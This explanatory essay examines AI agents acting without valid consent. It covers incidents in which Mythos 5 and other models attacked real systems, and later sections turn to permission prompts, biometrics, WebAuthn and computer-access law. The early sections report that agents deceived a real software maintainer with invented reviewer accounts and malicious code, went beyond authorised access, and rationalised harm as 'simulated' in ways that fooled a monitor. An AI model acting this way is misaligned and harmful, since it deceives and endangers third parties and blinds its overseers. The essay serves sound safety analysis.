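The research model, the one that stopped by itself, did so mostly by luck. In July Anthropic had taken this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might behave better. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would have had about a two in three chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth. The rate did depend on the evidence. It was zero when Anthropic substituted a fictitious company, and 100% when Anthropic wrote into the model's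 reasoning that the situation was real.

Part of the problem seems to be that models tend to continue what they have already started. Anthropic inserted a user message restricting Mythos 5 to systems named in the task. When the message came immediately before the next action, the model stopped in 90% of re-runs, but with three of its own turns in between, it stopped in only 40%. The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. This casts some doubt on whether a better prompt would have been enough, at least for a task that runs to nearly 1,900 actions. But a limit stated at the outset might hold up better than these figures suggest, because the model would have read it before committing to a plan.

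### Did the models mean it?

It is harder to determine whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed in the simulation. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but its answers were not impartial. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers to a question framed as a private note that the operators would not read.

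Mythos 5 also contradicted itself. When it admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or scaled back its actions. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the estimate to 1 or 2%, although it had no new evidence, only a reason to want a lower number.

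The research model was more forthcoming. When asked about its reasoning after it had concluded it was in a simulation, it always admitted at least some bias, and 60% of its answers admitted it fully. These admissions are weak evidence, because the question practically accused the model of explaining away inconvenient results.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5 with interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity directly. One tool describes that activity in ordinary prose. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description implied that the environment was real, though the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. Another tool detected traces of words such as "probably" slightly more often where the model described its environment as simulated than in comparable passages (11.6% of positions against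 8.2%).

Among 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless, 103 (4%) came with stable signs of rationalisation, such as a description of the model "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing a justification at the time, so the tool may simply have described the text. Such tools can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence that Mythos 5 was less sure than it sounded, which seems about right.

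### From operational failure to biased reasoning

By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's own statements were too little evidence to support such firm claims about what the models believed. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before. It still finds no sign that the models had goals of their own, coordinated with each other, or hid what they had done.

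The change is justified, mainly because Mythos 5 barely changed its actions in response to strong evidence against its stated belief. Recklessness better describes Opus 4.7, which never properly considered whether anyone had agreed. The early Opus 4.6 was similar in that none of its reasoning questioned its authorisation, though Anthropic has examined that incident only briefly. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach strangers' systems, but not what they did once the evidence had accumulated. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. In simulated versions of the scenario, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but not rarely.

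Both accounts come from Anthropic. The company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, that gives METR access to transcripts and staff. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a separate project on how much AI speeds up the company's research.

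### Habits from training, and monitors that believe them

Models do much of their training in simulated environments, where the thought "this isn't real" is usually correct. In one exercise, Mythos 5 had no payment card of its own but could see a colleague's. It noted that using the card without clear authorisation was potentially financial misuse, then paid with it on the grounds that this was a sandbox. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts with this sort of justification in about 0.025% of the model's training episodes, including attempts to guess passwords and to reset the passwords of other accounts. No real colleague lost money, but a model that practises ignoring consent when it thinks nobody is real could ignore a real person's consent if it mistakes a real situation for a simulated one.

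Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the bias. Its frequency did not rise during training, which suggests that training did not steadily reward it. Anthropic probably made the bias worse by releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries. It had also trained a version with these exercises, which included making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. The released version was also penalised during training for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers dropping the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the released model averaged 4.1.

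Biased reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as the model that produces it. Anthropic ran a Claude-based monitor, which reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning would not work in every case. In the research model's case, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had eventually written that it was doing harm.

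## Agreement obtained by deception or without understanding

During AISI's test in July 2026, Mythos 5 lied to the maintainer of a real open-source software project, who decided which proposed changes went in, to try to get him to approve a harmful one. If he had approved it, every check would have passed, and he would have given the approval himself, with his own login. But he would have been approving something very different from what he had been told about.

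### The maintainer and the invented reviewer

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The agents already had internet access, so none had to escape from a sandbox, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

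In *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding describes the worst run, which lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the fictional network, and chance matches led it to two developers who had nothing to do with the exercise. It wrongly concluded that their software would get it to its target.

The maintainer saw what looked like a user offering to fix a crash. The proposed change contained a fix, but it also hid malicious code. The agent controlled that user's account and a second one, which it used to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change and found it safe. Further messages under other invented names urged the maintainer to accept the change. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the files sent with those messages.

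In the end the maintainer approved nothing. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed the malicious code and warned him publicly. The agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and argued back from both accounts. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request. Running the code gave the agent brief access to that environment. Demir had suspected this might happen and isolated the code for that reason, so he probably came closer to informed consent than anyone else in the episode.

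AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". The agent proposed the change without using a stolen identity, but it needed the maintainer's authority to get the change accepted. Some of its emails were also meant to capture GitHub credentials so that it could approve the change itself. In another run, GitHub suspended an account that Mythos 5 had created, and the model appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

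Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. Those conditions explain how an agent could reach GitHub, but not why it invented a reviewer. A mistake in the instructions is a more plausible reason. In the two most serious runs, the instructions mistakenly put the intended way into the network off limits, which made an honest solution very difficult or impossible. But AISI also saw agents go out of bounds in runs where the instructions were sufficient. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or not to.

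AISI could not say in August whether Mythos 5 understood that the maintainer was real. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point just before the model submitted the code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and simulated the tool responses that followed. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope when asked directly. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 samples.

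Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, newer models began the attack far less often than Mythos 5. Both findings can be true, since an attack can become much less common and still be frequent.

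### A hired worker in 2023

According to The Record, AISI thinks deception aimed at people sets its incident apart from those at OpenAI and Anthropic. A well-known precedent, however, appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), which describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs, and messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, apparently half in jest, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

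The researchers had asked GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Nobody had told it to lie, but it had a lot of help in other respects. It could not use a browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the pages to it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who went through the published log, pointed out that the researcher had also suggested TaskRabbit. Mythos 5 chose its target and invented its reviewer without such help. The GPT-4 episode is a single conversation with an early version of the model, so it shows that GPT-4 could deceive a person with a lie, but not how often it would do so or whether it could have found and hired the worker by itself.

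The worker agreed to solve a puzzle for a customer, and did so. Whether the lie invalidates his consent depends on how much the answer to his question mattered to him.

### Deal-breakers

The philosopher Tom Dougherty examined this problem in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, published in 2013. He was arguing against the common view that it is only a minor wrong to get someone into bed by lying about, say, one's job or one's romantic intentions. A fact is a deal-breaker for someone if they would be unwilling to go ahead, all things considered, given that fact. His argument can be set out like this:

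1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without their valid consent.
2. The rights that people waive by consenting are the rights that they intend to waive.
3. Someone for whom a fact is a deal-breaker does not intend to permit an encounter of which that fact is true.
4. So a person deceived about a deal-breaker has not validly consented to the encounter that takes place.
5. So deceiving someone into sex by hiding a deal-breaker is seriously wrong.

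Few people would deny the first premise. The second fits the idea that consent gives each person control over what others may do to them. If I offer to lend you my ladder and you mishear me and take my car, I have not given up my right to the car, even if your mistake was honest. A critic could reply that consent is a public act, so what counts is what the person communicated. A similar disagreement arises over whether consent must be communicated at all.

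The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose someone gives ten dollars to a rich man who is pretending to be poor, and would have kept her money if she had known. One can say that she intended to give only to a poor man, and therefore never intended this gift. It seems at least as natural to say that she intended to give the money to him, and did so because of a false belief. On this second description, the deception is still wrong, but it corrupts her reasons for consenting without changing what she consented to.

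The best-known objection is that the argument applies to too many deceptions. People dye their hair, understate their age and exaggerate their interest in hiking. If any of these is a deal-breaker for a partner, the argument puts the liar in the same category as someone who had no consent at all. Dougherty replies that most small lies aren't about deal-breakers. He accepts the result for those that are, because each person gets to decide which features of a sexual encounter matter, however trivial they seem to others.

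That reply is hard to dismiss when it concerns people's own bodies, but it doesn't settle the matter. Neil Manson argues in *How Not to Think about the Ethics of Deceiving into Sex* (2017) that Dougherty's conclusion is unwarranted. In *Not What I Agreed To* (2021), Emily Tilton and Jonathan Ichikawa prefer to ask what the person agreed to under the ordinary conventions of language. On this view, some deceptions lead to an act that the person never agreed to, while white lies leave the agreement intact. This avoids condemning the hiker but gives less protection to people with unusual deal-breakers.

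The objection is somewhat weaker when the argument is applied to computer systems instead of sex. The first premise no longer applies as it stands, because access without consent can be anything from trivial to disastrous. A maintainer might refuse all changes from people who falsely claim to use his software every day. If a contributor tells that lie when submitting a harmless spelling correction, Dougherty's reasoning implies that the maintainer did not consent to the correction. That sounds odd, but it need not be alarming, because the wrong can be trivial too.

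### What an agent might hide

The easiest case is an agent that conceals how much access it wants. Suppose Ana's agent asks Ben for permission to read the code and obtains a token that also lets it submit changes. Ben agreed only to let it read the code, so on any of these theories he has not agreed to let it submit changes, regardless of what he would have done if he had known.

Hiding a purpose is different, because the person may know exactly which act they are permitting. An agent could truthfully ask Ben for read access and conceal that it wants to look for passwords in the code. Dougherty's argument is relevant here, since Ben would refuse if he knew. The maintainer's case has elements of both. He would have known he was accepting a change, but the change contained code he had not knowingly agreed to, and its purpose would have been a deal-breaker for almost anyone in his position.

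People differ most over whether it matters that they are dealing with an AI. It is a deal-breaker for some open-source projects, which refuse code written by AI, while other maintainers care only whether the code works. The TaskRabbit worker could have held either view. His question suggests that the answer mattered to him, but if he would have solved the puzzle for a robot at the same price, Dougherty's argument does not show that his consent was invalid. The lie was still wrong, and it may also have wronged the website's operators, who used the puzzle to keep programs out and had not authorised the worker to let one in.

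An agent usually can't know which facts would make each person refuse, and that ignorance can reduce its blame or its developer's. Ignorance is no longer an excuse once a person asks whether they are talking to a machine, or what a program will do with their files, because the agent then knows which fact to disclose before it relies on their agreement.

What a person would have refused is evidence about the limits of a permission they did give. Considering it is consistent with denying that Ben's hypothetical agreement could replace his actual agreement, because hypothetical agreement is supposed to create a permission that nobody gave. A hypothetical refusal can still be difficult to prove, and people sometimes discover a deal-breaker only after a deal has gone badly.

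Dougherty's second and third premises don't mention deception, so if they are true, a person who doesn't know about a deal-breaker hasn't consented either, even if everyone has been honest with them. Many approvals on computers would then not count as consent, because the relevant facts are on the screen but the person has stopped reading.

### Saying yes by habit

Coding agents often ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these prompts. The company gave this as a reason to automate some of the decisions, since people who approve nearly everything tend to stop paying close attention.

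The figure is compatible with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Suppose that one prompt in 100 requests something the user would refuse if they understood it. A perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of the prompts, and one who never reads them would approve 100%. Real users refused more often than either, presumably because they sometimes wanted the agent to try another approach. Measuring habituation requires knowing how often users approve the bad requests, which can't be calculated from an overall approval rate.

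In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone. It works less well when the agent sends a message in a colleague's name, because by the time anyone interrupts, the recipient already believes the colleague wrote it.

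Habituation isn't inevitable. In their 2013 study *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Google Chrome users clicked through about 70% of its warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. Firefox users clicked through a third of their browser's connection warnings. The design of a warning and the kind of danger therefore appear to matter. But a browser warning interrupts someone who is about to visit a dangerous site, whereas most of a coding agent's prompts concern steps in a job the user has asked for.

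### Do people understand consent screens?

People may pay little attention to OAuth consent screens, even though these appear less often than a coding agent's prompts. *My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!* (Serge Egelman, 2013) describes a laboratory experiment with Facebook's version of such a screen, which let people log in to other websites with their Facebook accounts. Varying how much data the websites requested, how trustworthy they were and how the screen was laid out had no observable effect on what people did, probably because they didn't read the screen.

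Yet 88% of the participants broadly understood what kind of data the websites would collect, and 15% refused to log in this way because of privacy concerns. They had apparently learned what such screens usually contain. Egelman considered this a form of informed consent, with the reservation that habit kept people from noticing how one website's request differed from another's. That reservation is serious for agents, because an agent that asks for unusual access can get approval from a person who is going by memory and consenting only to the usual request.

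*Cognitive Disconnect*, a 2014 study of the same Facebook system by Nicky Robinson and Joseph Bonneau, found that users generally understood what websites could read from their profiles but not the full extent of what the sites could post there. Users also expected a site's identity to limit what it would post, although Facebook enforced no such limit. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to delegate work to an agent, because that work involves posting, sending and changing things, which others will attribute to the person who delegated it. The study also found that people understood detailed, specific messages better than broad, vague ones.

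People may also worry about the wrong permissions. For *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2022), David Balash and colleagues had 214 people review the applications connected to their own Google accounts. Participants were most concerned about access to personal details such as their email address, and less concerned about access to their calendars, emails or stored files, which could reveal far more. The researchers suggest that people may have transferred their trust in Google to the applications.

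All three studies came before people commonly connected language-model agents to their accounts, and the first two concern Facebook logins from more than a decade ago. An agent probably makes the problem worse, because even a person who fully understands the permission "send email on your behalf" can't tell from it which emails the agent will send.

### Fewer questions or standing permission

One response is to ask less often and more precisely. *Beyond Permission Prompts* (Anthropic, October 2025) reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because the agent could work freely within set limits and had to ask only before going beyond them. Robinson and Bonneau's results suggest that naming the act would also help. A request to "submit this change under Ben's name" is easier to judge than a request to "use stored credentials".

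Who writes the prompt matters as much as how specific it is. An agent that describes its own request can mislead the user, as Mythos 5 tried to mislead the maintainer, or pass on its own mistaken belief. The software around the agent should therefore fill in whatever it can verify, such as the account, the system and the action. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about harm when asked directly, even while it continued to attack when left to its task. For details the software can't verify, a separate copy of a model could therefore answer a direct question about harm for the user before the prompt appears. It would still get some answers wrong, as Mythos 5 did before it had seen enough evidence.

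The alternative is standing permission, which is in principle no less valid. Faden and Beauchamp allow people to authorise broadly, through general guidelines. Ben may think harder about one rule he writes when he has time than about the fortieth prompt of the day. But a standing permission has to cover situations he hasn't imagined, and some of them will contain deal-breakers. It also tends to stay in force after the reason for it has gone, like the token he left behind for a nightly job.

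Standing permission is reasonable for acts that are easy to reverse and affect only the person who gives it, but anything that sends a message, spends money, deletes data or opens a new system should require a new, specific approval. A request from Ana's agent to use Ben's token still has to go to Ben. It may be one of the few prompts he reads, because an agent that respects other people's credentials will seldom need to send him one.

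Automatic approval can reduce the remaining questions further, but it also lets through some actions that users don't want. When Anthropic tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier approved 17% of them. A tired person may well do worse, but Anthropic had no comparable figure for people. A classifier can refuse an action on a user's behalf or apply a rule the user has written. Without such a rule, its approval is a prediction of the user's answer, with the same weakness as any other hypothetical consent.

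## Fingerprints, faces and proof that a person is present

A prompt asking Ben to approve a change under his name is useful only if Ben answers it himself. A program that operates his computer may be able to click the button itself. Requiring his fingerprint or face ties the answer to his body, which is much harder to transfer than a token. But his finger or face can be at the sensor when he doesn't mean to approve anything or doesn't know what he is approving.

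### What a match establishes

When Ben sets up a fingerprint reader, the device stores a mathematical description of his fingerprint, called a template. It then accepts any scan that is similar enough to the template. Two scans of one finger are never quite identical, so engineers have to choose how much difference to tolerate. Unlike a correct password, a match is therefore a matter of probability. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, require that a stranger's scan match at most once in 10,000 attempts, and recommend that the system reject the right person less than 5% of the time.

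The service that requests the check usually receives very little information. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, fingerprint templates never leave the device, and an app receives only a pass or fail result. This protects privacy, but it also means the app cannot distinguish one enrolled finger from another. If Ben has enrolled his daughter's finger on his tablet so that she can play games, her finger will also pass checks meant for him.

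Some systems also test whether the sensor is reading a live body rather than a photograph or a replica, though a sleeping person may still pass. NIST requires such a test for faces and recommends it for fingerprints and irises.

NIST also warns that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets", because other people can often obtain them online or without consent. They are also hard to replace, since Ben can't change his face as he would a password, and methods for cancelling a compromised template are not widely available. NIST therefore permits biometrics only together with a physical device that the person holds, and requires services to offer a non-biometric alternative. Most of the security comes from the device and its sensor. As with the exposed Hugging Face tokens, being able to see Ben's face doesn't give anyone permission to use it as his credential.

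### Voices

NIST bars voice comparison altogether. Models can easily produce somebody else's voice, even without being asked. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, described a test in which the model exclaimed "No!" and continued, unprompted, in a voice resembling the tester's. OpenAI called such cases rare and added a classifier to stop the model from speaking in voices the company had not approved.

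The tester had agreed to talk to the model, but probably not to be imitated by it, which raises a question of consent. But no system checked the voice, and the model did not gain access to anything. The imitation also seems to have been a fault in generating speech, not a step towards some task.

The incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI disclosed in 2026 involved tokens, passwords and similar digital secrets. As far as the published accounts show, no agent in them used a person's fingerprint, face or voice on its own initiative to get into a system. There may be unreported cases elsewhere, but the current concern about agents and biometrics is mostly what happens after a person has passed the check.

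### Presence, verification and consent in WebAuthn

WebAuthn is the web standard behind passkeys, which let people log in with a device instead of a password. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) finalised its third version in August 2026 and published a draft of the fourth in September. A login goes roughly like this:

1. When Ben registers, his phone or security key creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key and never sees the private one.
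2. When he returns, the website sends a random number, called a challenge.
3. His device asks for a gesture, such as a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
4. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge, together with the website's address and some information about the gesture.
5. The website verifies the signature with the public key.

The signature works for only one challenge at one website, so a thief can't reuse a stolen copy to gain access later, as they could with a password or a bearer token.

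W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) defines two terms that people often confuse. "User presence" means that somebody, no matter who, interacted with the device, typically by touching it. "User verification" requires something that distinguishes individuals, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. It indicates to the website that the same user has come back, but not who that user is. W3C notes that this "user" may be several people who share a PIN or have all enrolled their fingerprints.

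"User consent" requires much more than presence or verification. W3C defines it as the user agreeing with what they are being asked, which "encompasses reading and understanding prompts". The device reports presence and verification to the website as one bit each, but it has no bit for consent, and it is hard to see how a sensor could detect consent.

Yet W3C also writes that a user who makes the gesture "provides consent", and treats the signature as the device's assertion that the user consented to a particular transaction. Both can't be literally true of someone who touches the sensor without reading. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the gesture is effective consent because it satisfies the system's rules. It is often good evidence that the user authorised the transaction, but it is not the authorisation itself.

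A user can also consent to a passkey without being present when it is created. If the user has already agreed to have one, a website may ask the browser to create it without a prominent prompt, and the device then does not have to check that the user is present or verify them.

### Adding a deliberate gesture

Meaning to respond to a request takes more than being present but less than understanding the request. NIST calls this authentication intent, and a login process demonstrates it by requiring an explicit response to each request. This is meant to make it harder for malicious software to use someone's credential without their knowledge. A face scan doesn't necessarily show intent, because a phone's camera may capture the owner's face while they are reading the news. In such cases NIST requires a further step, such as pressing a button.

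To pay with Face ID through Apple's payment system, the user double-clicks a physical button and then looks at the phone. According to Apple's *Uses for Optic ID, Face ID, and Touch ID*, the button is linked directly to the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, so malicious software can't easily fake the click. For payments in apps and on the web, the double-click expires after 60 seconds. An agent that can operate everything on the screen still can't physically press this button, so pressing it is better evidence that a person is present than pressing any on-screen button.

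With Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint system, a single touch both supplies the fingerprint and confirms the intent to pay. This is usually convenient and harmless, since people seldom touch the sensor by accident, but they may touch it for a reason other than paying.

### A sleeping woman and two fitness apps

Irish Legal News' *And finally… eye phone* reports that a Chinese man, identified only as Huang, used his sleeping ex-girlfriend's fingerprint to unlock her phone and her face to open her banking app. He transferred about 150,000 yuan (nearly £18,000) to himself. A court sentenced him to three years and six months in prison and fined him 20,000 yuan.

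The other example is from Apple's App Store, where in 2018 two apps called "Fitness Balance app" and "Calories Tracker app" asked users to scan a finger to see personalised diet recommendations. While the finger was on the sensor, a payment request for $99.99, $119.99 or €139.99 appeared for about a second. If the user had a card connected to their Apple account, the payment went through. WeLiveSecurity's *Scam iOS apps promise fitness, steal money instead* (2018) draws on accounts that users posted on Reddit. It reports that Apple removed both apps after complaints.

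| Person | Identity | Presence | Intention | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's ex-girlfriend | Correct | Her body was there, but she was asleep | None | None |
| Fitness-app user | Correct | Yes, and awake | To scan a finger, not to pay | Knew about the scan but not the payment |

"Presence" in the technical sense requires very little. A sensor that records a touch would have recorded the sleeping woman's. A separate button would not have protected her either, since Huang was in the room and could have pressed it himself. Such a button protects against software much better than it protects against a person who is holding the phone.

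A test of attention is more relevant to consent. Face ID normally checks that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device. This requires the user to be awake, but it doesn't show that they agree to anything. Apple turns the check off when its screen reader for blind users is active, and other users can disable it too.

The fitness-app users are the harder case because they acted deliberately, and could be said to have consented to a payment and been careless about reading the screen. But unlike the woman who gave ten dollars to the rich man, they didn't know they were handing over money. One second also isn't a fair chance to read a request and lift a finger, so their failure to object can't count as tacit consent.

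WeLiveSecurity pointed out that the iPhone X, which had Face ID instead of Touch ID, protected its owners from this trick because they had to double-click to pay. The gesture helps partly because people use it for payments. A request to scan a finger for a diet plan sounds plausible, but a request to "double-click to pay" reveals that the user is being charged. The double-click still doesn't show whether the user noticed the amount.

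### Signing the details

A login signature shows that somebody with Ben's device responded to a website's challenge. For a payment, the bank also wants to know what he approved. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2023) builds on WebAuthn by including the merchant, the amount and the currency in the data the device signs, so the bank can check them before it releases the money.

In WebAuthn the device computes a signature of the form

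Sign(*k*, *a* ‖ H(*c*)),

where *k* is the private key and *a* is the device's own data, including the bits for presence and verification. The browser supplies *c*, and ‖ means that the device joins the two pieces together. H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string that changes if the text changes. For a payment, *c* contains the details of the transaction.

Suppose Ben approves a payment of €40 to a bookshop. If the shop asks the bank for €400, the bank can refuse because the amount doesn't match *c*. If someone alters *c* to read €400, H(*c*) changes and the signature no longer verifies. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the signature supports only "Ben says pay the bookshop €40", whereas a bearer token lets its holder make Ben "say" anything within the grant scope.

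The screen is the weak point, because the device signs a hash that it received from elsewhere and doesn't examine what *c* contains. Ben therefore depends on the browser to show him the same details that his device will sign, and he has to read them. Signing would not have helped the fitness-app users much if the details had still flashed past in a second. It might have left them worse off, because the apps' developer could have presented a valid signature for exactly $119.99.

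### Approving an agent's action with a hardware key

Yubico's YubiKey is a small hardware key that a person connects to a computer and touches to log in. On July 21, 2026, the company released version 5.8 of the key's built-in software, which it promotes for signing documents, confirming payments and approving what AI agents do (Yubico, 2026).

The website of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind many login standards, carries an excerpt from a news article about the release. In the article's example, an agent is about to change the structure of a database, and a person touches the key. According to the article, this proves that "a human consciously authorized that specific action".

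By W3C's definitions, touching a security key establishes that someone is present but not who they are, so the key must also ask for a PIN or a fingerprint to identify who gave the approval. Even then, the key can't detect whether the person knew what they were approving. They may have touched it out of habit, as people approve other prompts, or to make the requests stop, which NIST lists as a threat called "authentication fatigue".

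The feature is also less finished than the announcement suggests. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* describes the signing extension as a preview that will probably change before the standard is final, and warns against relying on some of the related code in production. The extension signs only the message, without the browser's or the device's data. The bits that record presence and verification are part of the device's data, so the signature doesn't include them. Whoever checks it must find out some other way what the key required of its user. Support for payments is further along, though the latest version of W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* is still a draft.

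The underlying protocol, CTAP 2.3, is older than the product. Yubico's *CTAP 2.3* (2026) gives the protocol's publication date as February 26 and describes it as an incremental update. Web applications can use its features only where browsers support them. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) set up a working group on how agents should authenticate and act for people. It also started work on payments by agents, with contributions from Google and Mastercard. There is still no settled way for a person to sign an agent's action.

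Even so, the idea would handle the case of Ana and Ben better than most. Suppose the company's repository accepted a change only with a fresh signature from the named author's hardware key. Ana's agent could still find Ben's old token, but the token would not be enough. The agent would have to send the change to Ben, who could read it and decide whether to touch his key. If he did, the repository would have evidence that Ben acted on this change, rather than only that he once created a token.

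Ben has to be present for each signature, so a company would have to reserve signatures, like prompts on his phone, for a few serious actions.

### After the login

Most services ask for a fingerprint or a key only at the start of a session. After that, the website typically relies on a cookie, a piece of data that the browser attaches to each request. An agent working in the same browser sends the same cookie, so even the best login hardware can't show whether the person or the agent is acting hours later.

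Delegated tokens have the same weakness. NIST forbids services from treating an access token by itself as a sign that the person is present, because the token may remain valid long after they have left.

Time limits help, but they were designed for people. NIST requires services to end a session after a period of inactivity, which starts again whenever there is activity. This is a reasonable way to tell whether Ben has walked away if only he can generate activity. If an agent is working in his session, its requests may keep the session open after he has gone home, until it reaches the separate limit on its total length.

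A service can also watch for signs that somebody else has taken over, such as a change in typing rhythm or location. NIST allows this but notes the risk to privacy. These signs would also be a poor test of consent, because an agent that Ben has asked to tidy his files types no more like him than one he doesn't know about.

Asking for the fingerprint again before a serious action is more reliable, as long as the prompt identifies the agent and the action. If the prompt reads only "confirm it's you", Ben may assume it is about whatever he is doing at the time. Like the fitness-app users, he would then be touching the sensor for one purpose while the system recorded his approval of another.

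## Whose permission counts in law: the account holder or the system owner

In the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents used credentials without the owners' consent. Courts have mostly dealt with the reverse case, in which the account holder consents to somebody else's access and the system owner objects. For instance, Ben might read and understand the prompt, then touch his key to approve a change from Ana's agent, even though the company forbids AI agents in its repository. A court would have to decide whether his approval is enough. The answer also affects people who refused or were never asked, because if only the system owner can give permission, an account holder's refusal may not count for much either.

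### "Without authorization" in three American decisions

The main American law against breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). It applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 within a year can sue. Congress defined neither "access" nor "without authorization". The law professor Orin Kerr (2003) complained in *Cybercrime's Scope* that no one knew what "access" meant or when it was "without authorization", and warned that some courts were close to treating every breach of a website's terms as a crime.

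*United States v. Nosal* (2016) concerned a borrowed password. David Nosal had left Korn/Ferry, an executive recruiting firm, to set up a competitor. Korn/Ferry cancelled his login and those of two colleagues who followed him. The two colleagues then copied information from the firm's database using the login of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to let them use it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Nosal's conviction by two votes to one. It read "without authorization" as "without permission" and held that the permission had to come from Korn/Ferry. Because the firm had revoked the former employees' access, the assistant's agreement did not authorize them to use the database.

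Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented because he thought the ruling endangered ordinary password sharing. He would have applied the statute only to people who had permission from neither the system owner nor a legitimate account holder. The majority answered that the case had little in common with asking a spouse to log in to an email account and print a boarding pass. The situations do differ, but the spouse also lacks the email company's permission, and Reinhardt found nothing in the majority's reading of the statute that would protect the spouse.

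A week later the same court decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that brought a person's social networks together in one place. Facebook users let it into their accounts, and it sent promotional messages to their friends. The court accepted that Power could at first reasonably have taken the users' consent as permission. It also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. But Facebook then sent Power a letter telling it to stop, and Power carried on. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the decision lets a platform revoke an outside company's access even if users want that company in their accounts.

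In *Power Ventures*, the court compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank throws him out and bans him. He has his friend's permission to open the box, but he also needs the bank's permission to be in the building. The comparison is persuasive largely because the shotgun gives the bank a good reason to exclude him. But the court's rule would apply equally if the bank turned away a polite, unarmed friend because it wanted its customers to come in person and see its advertisements.

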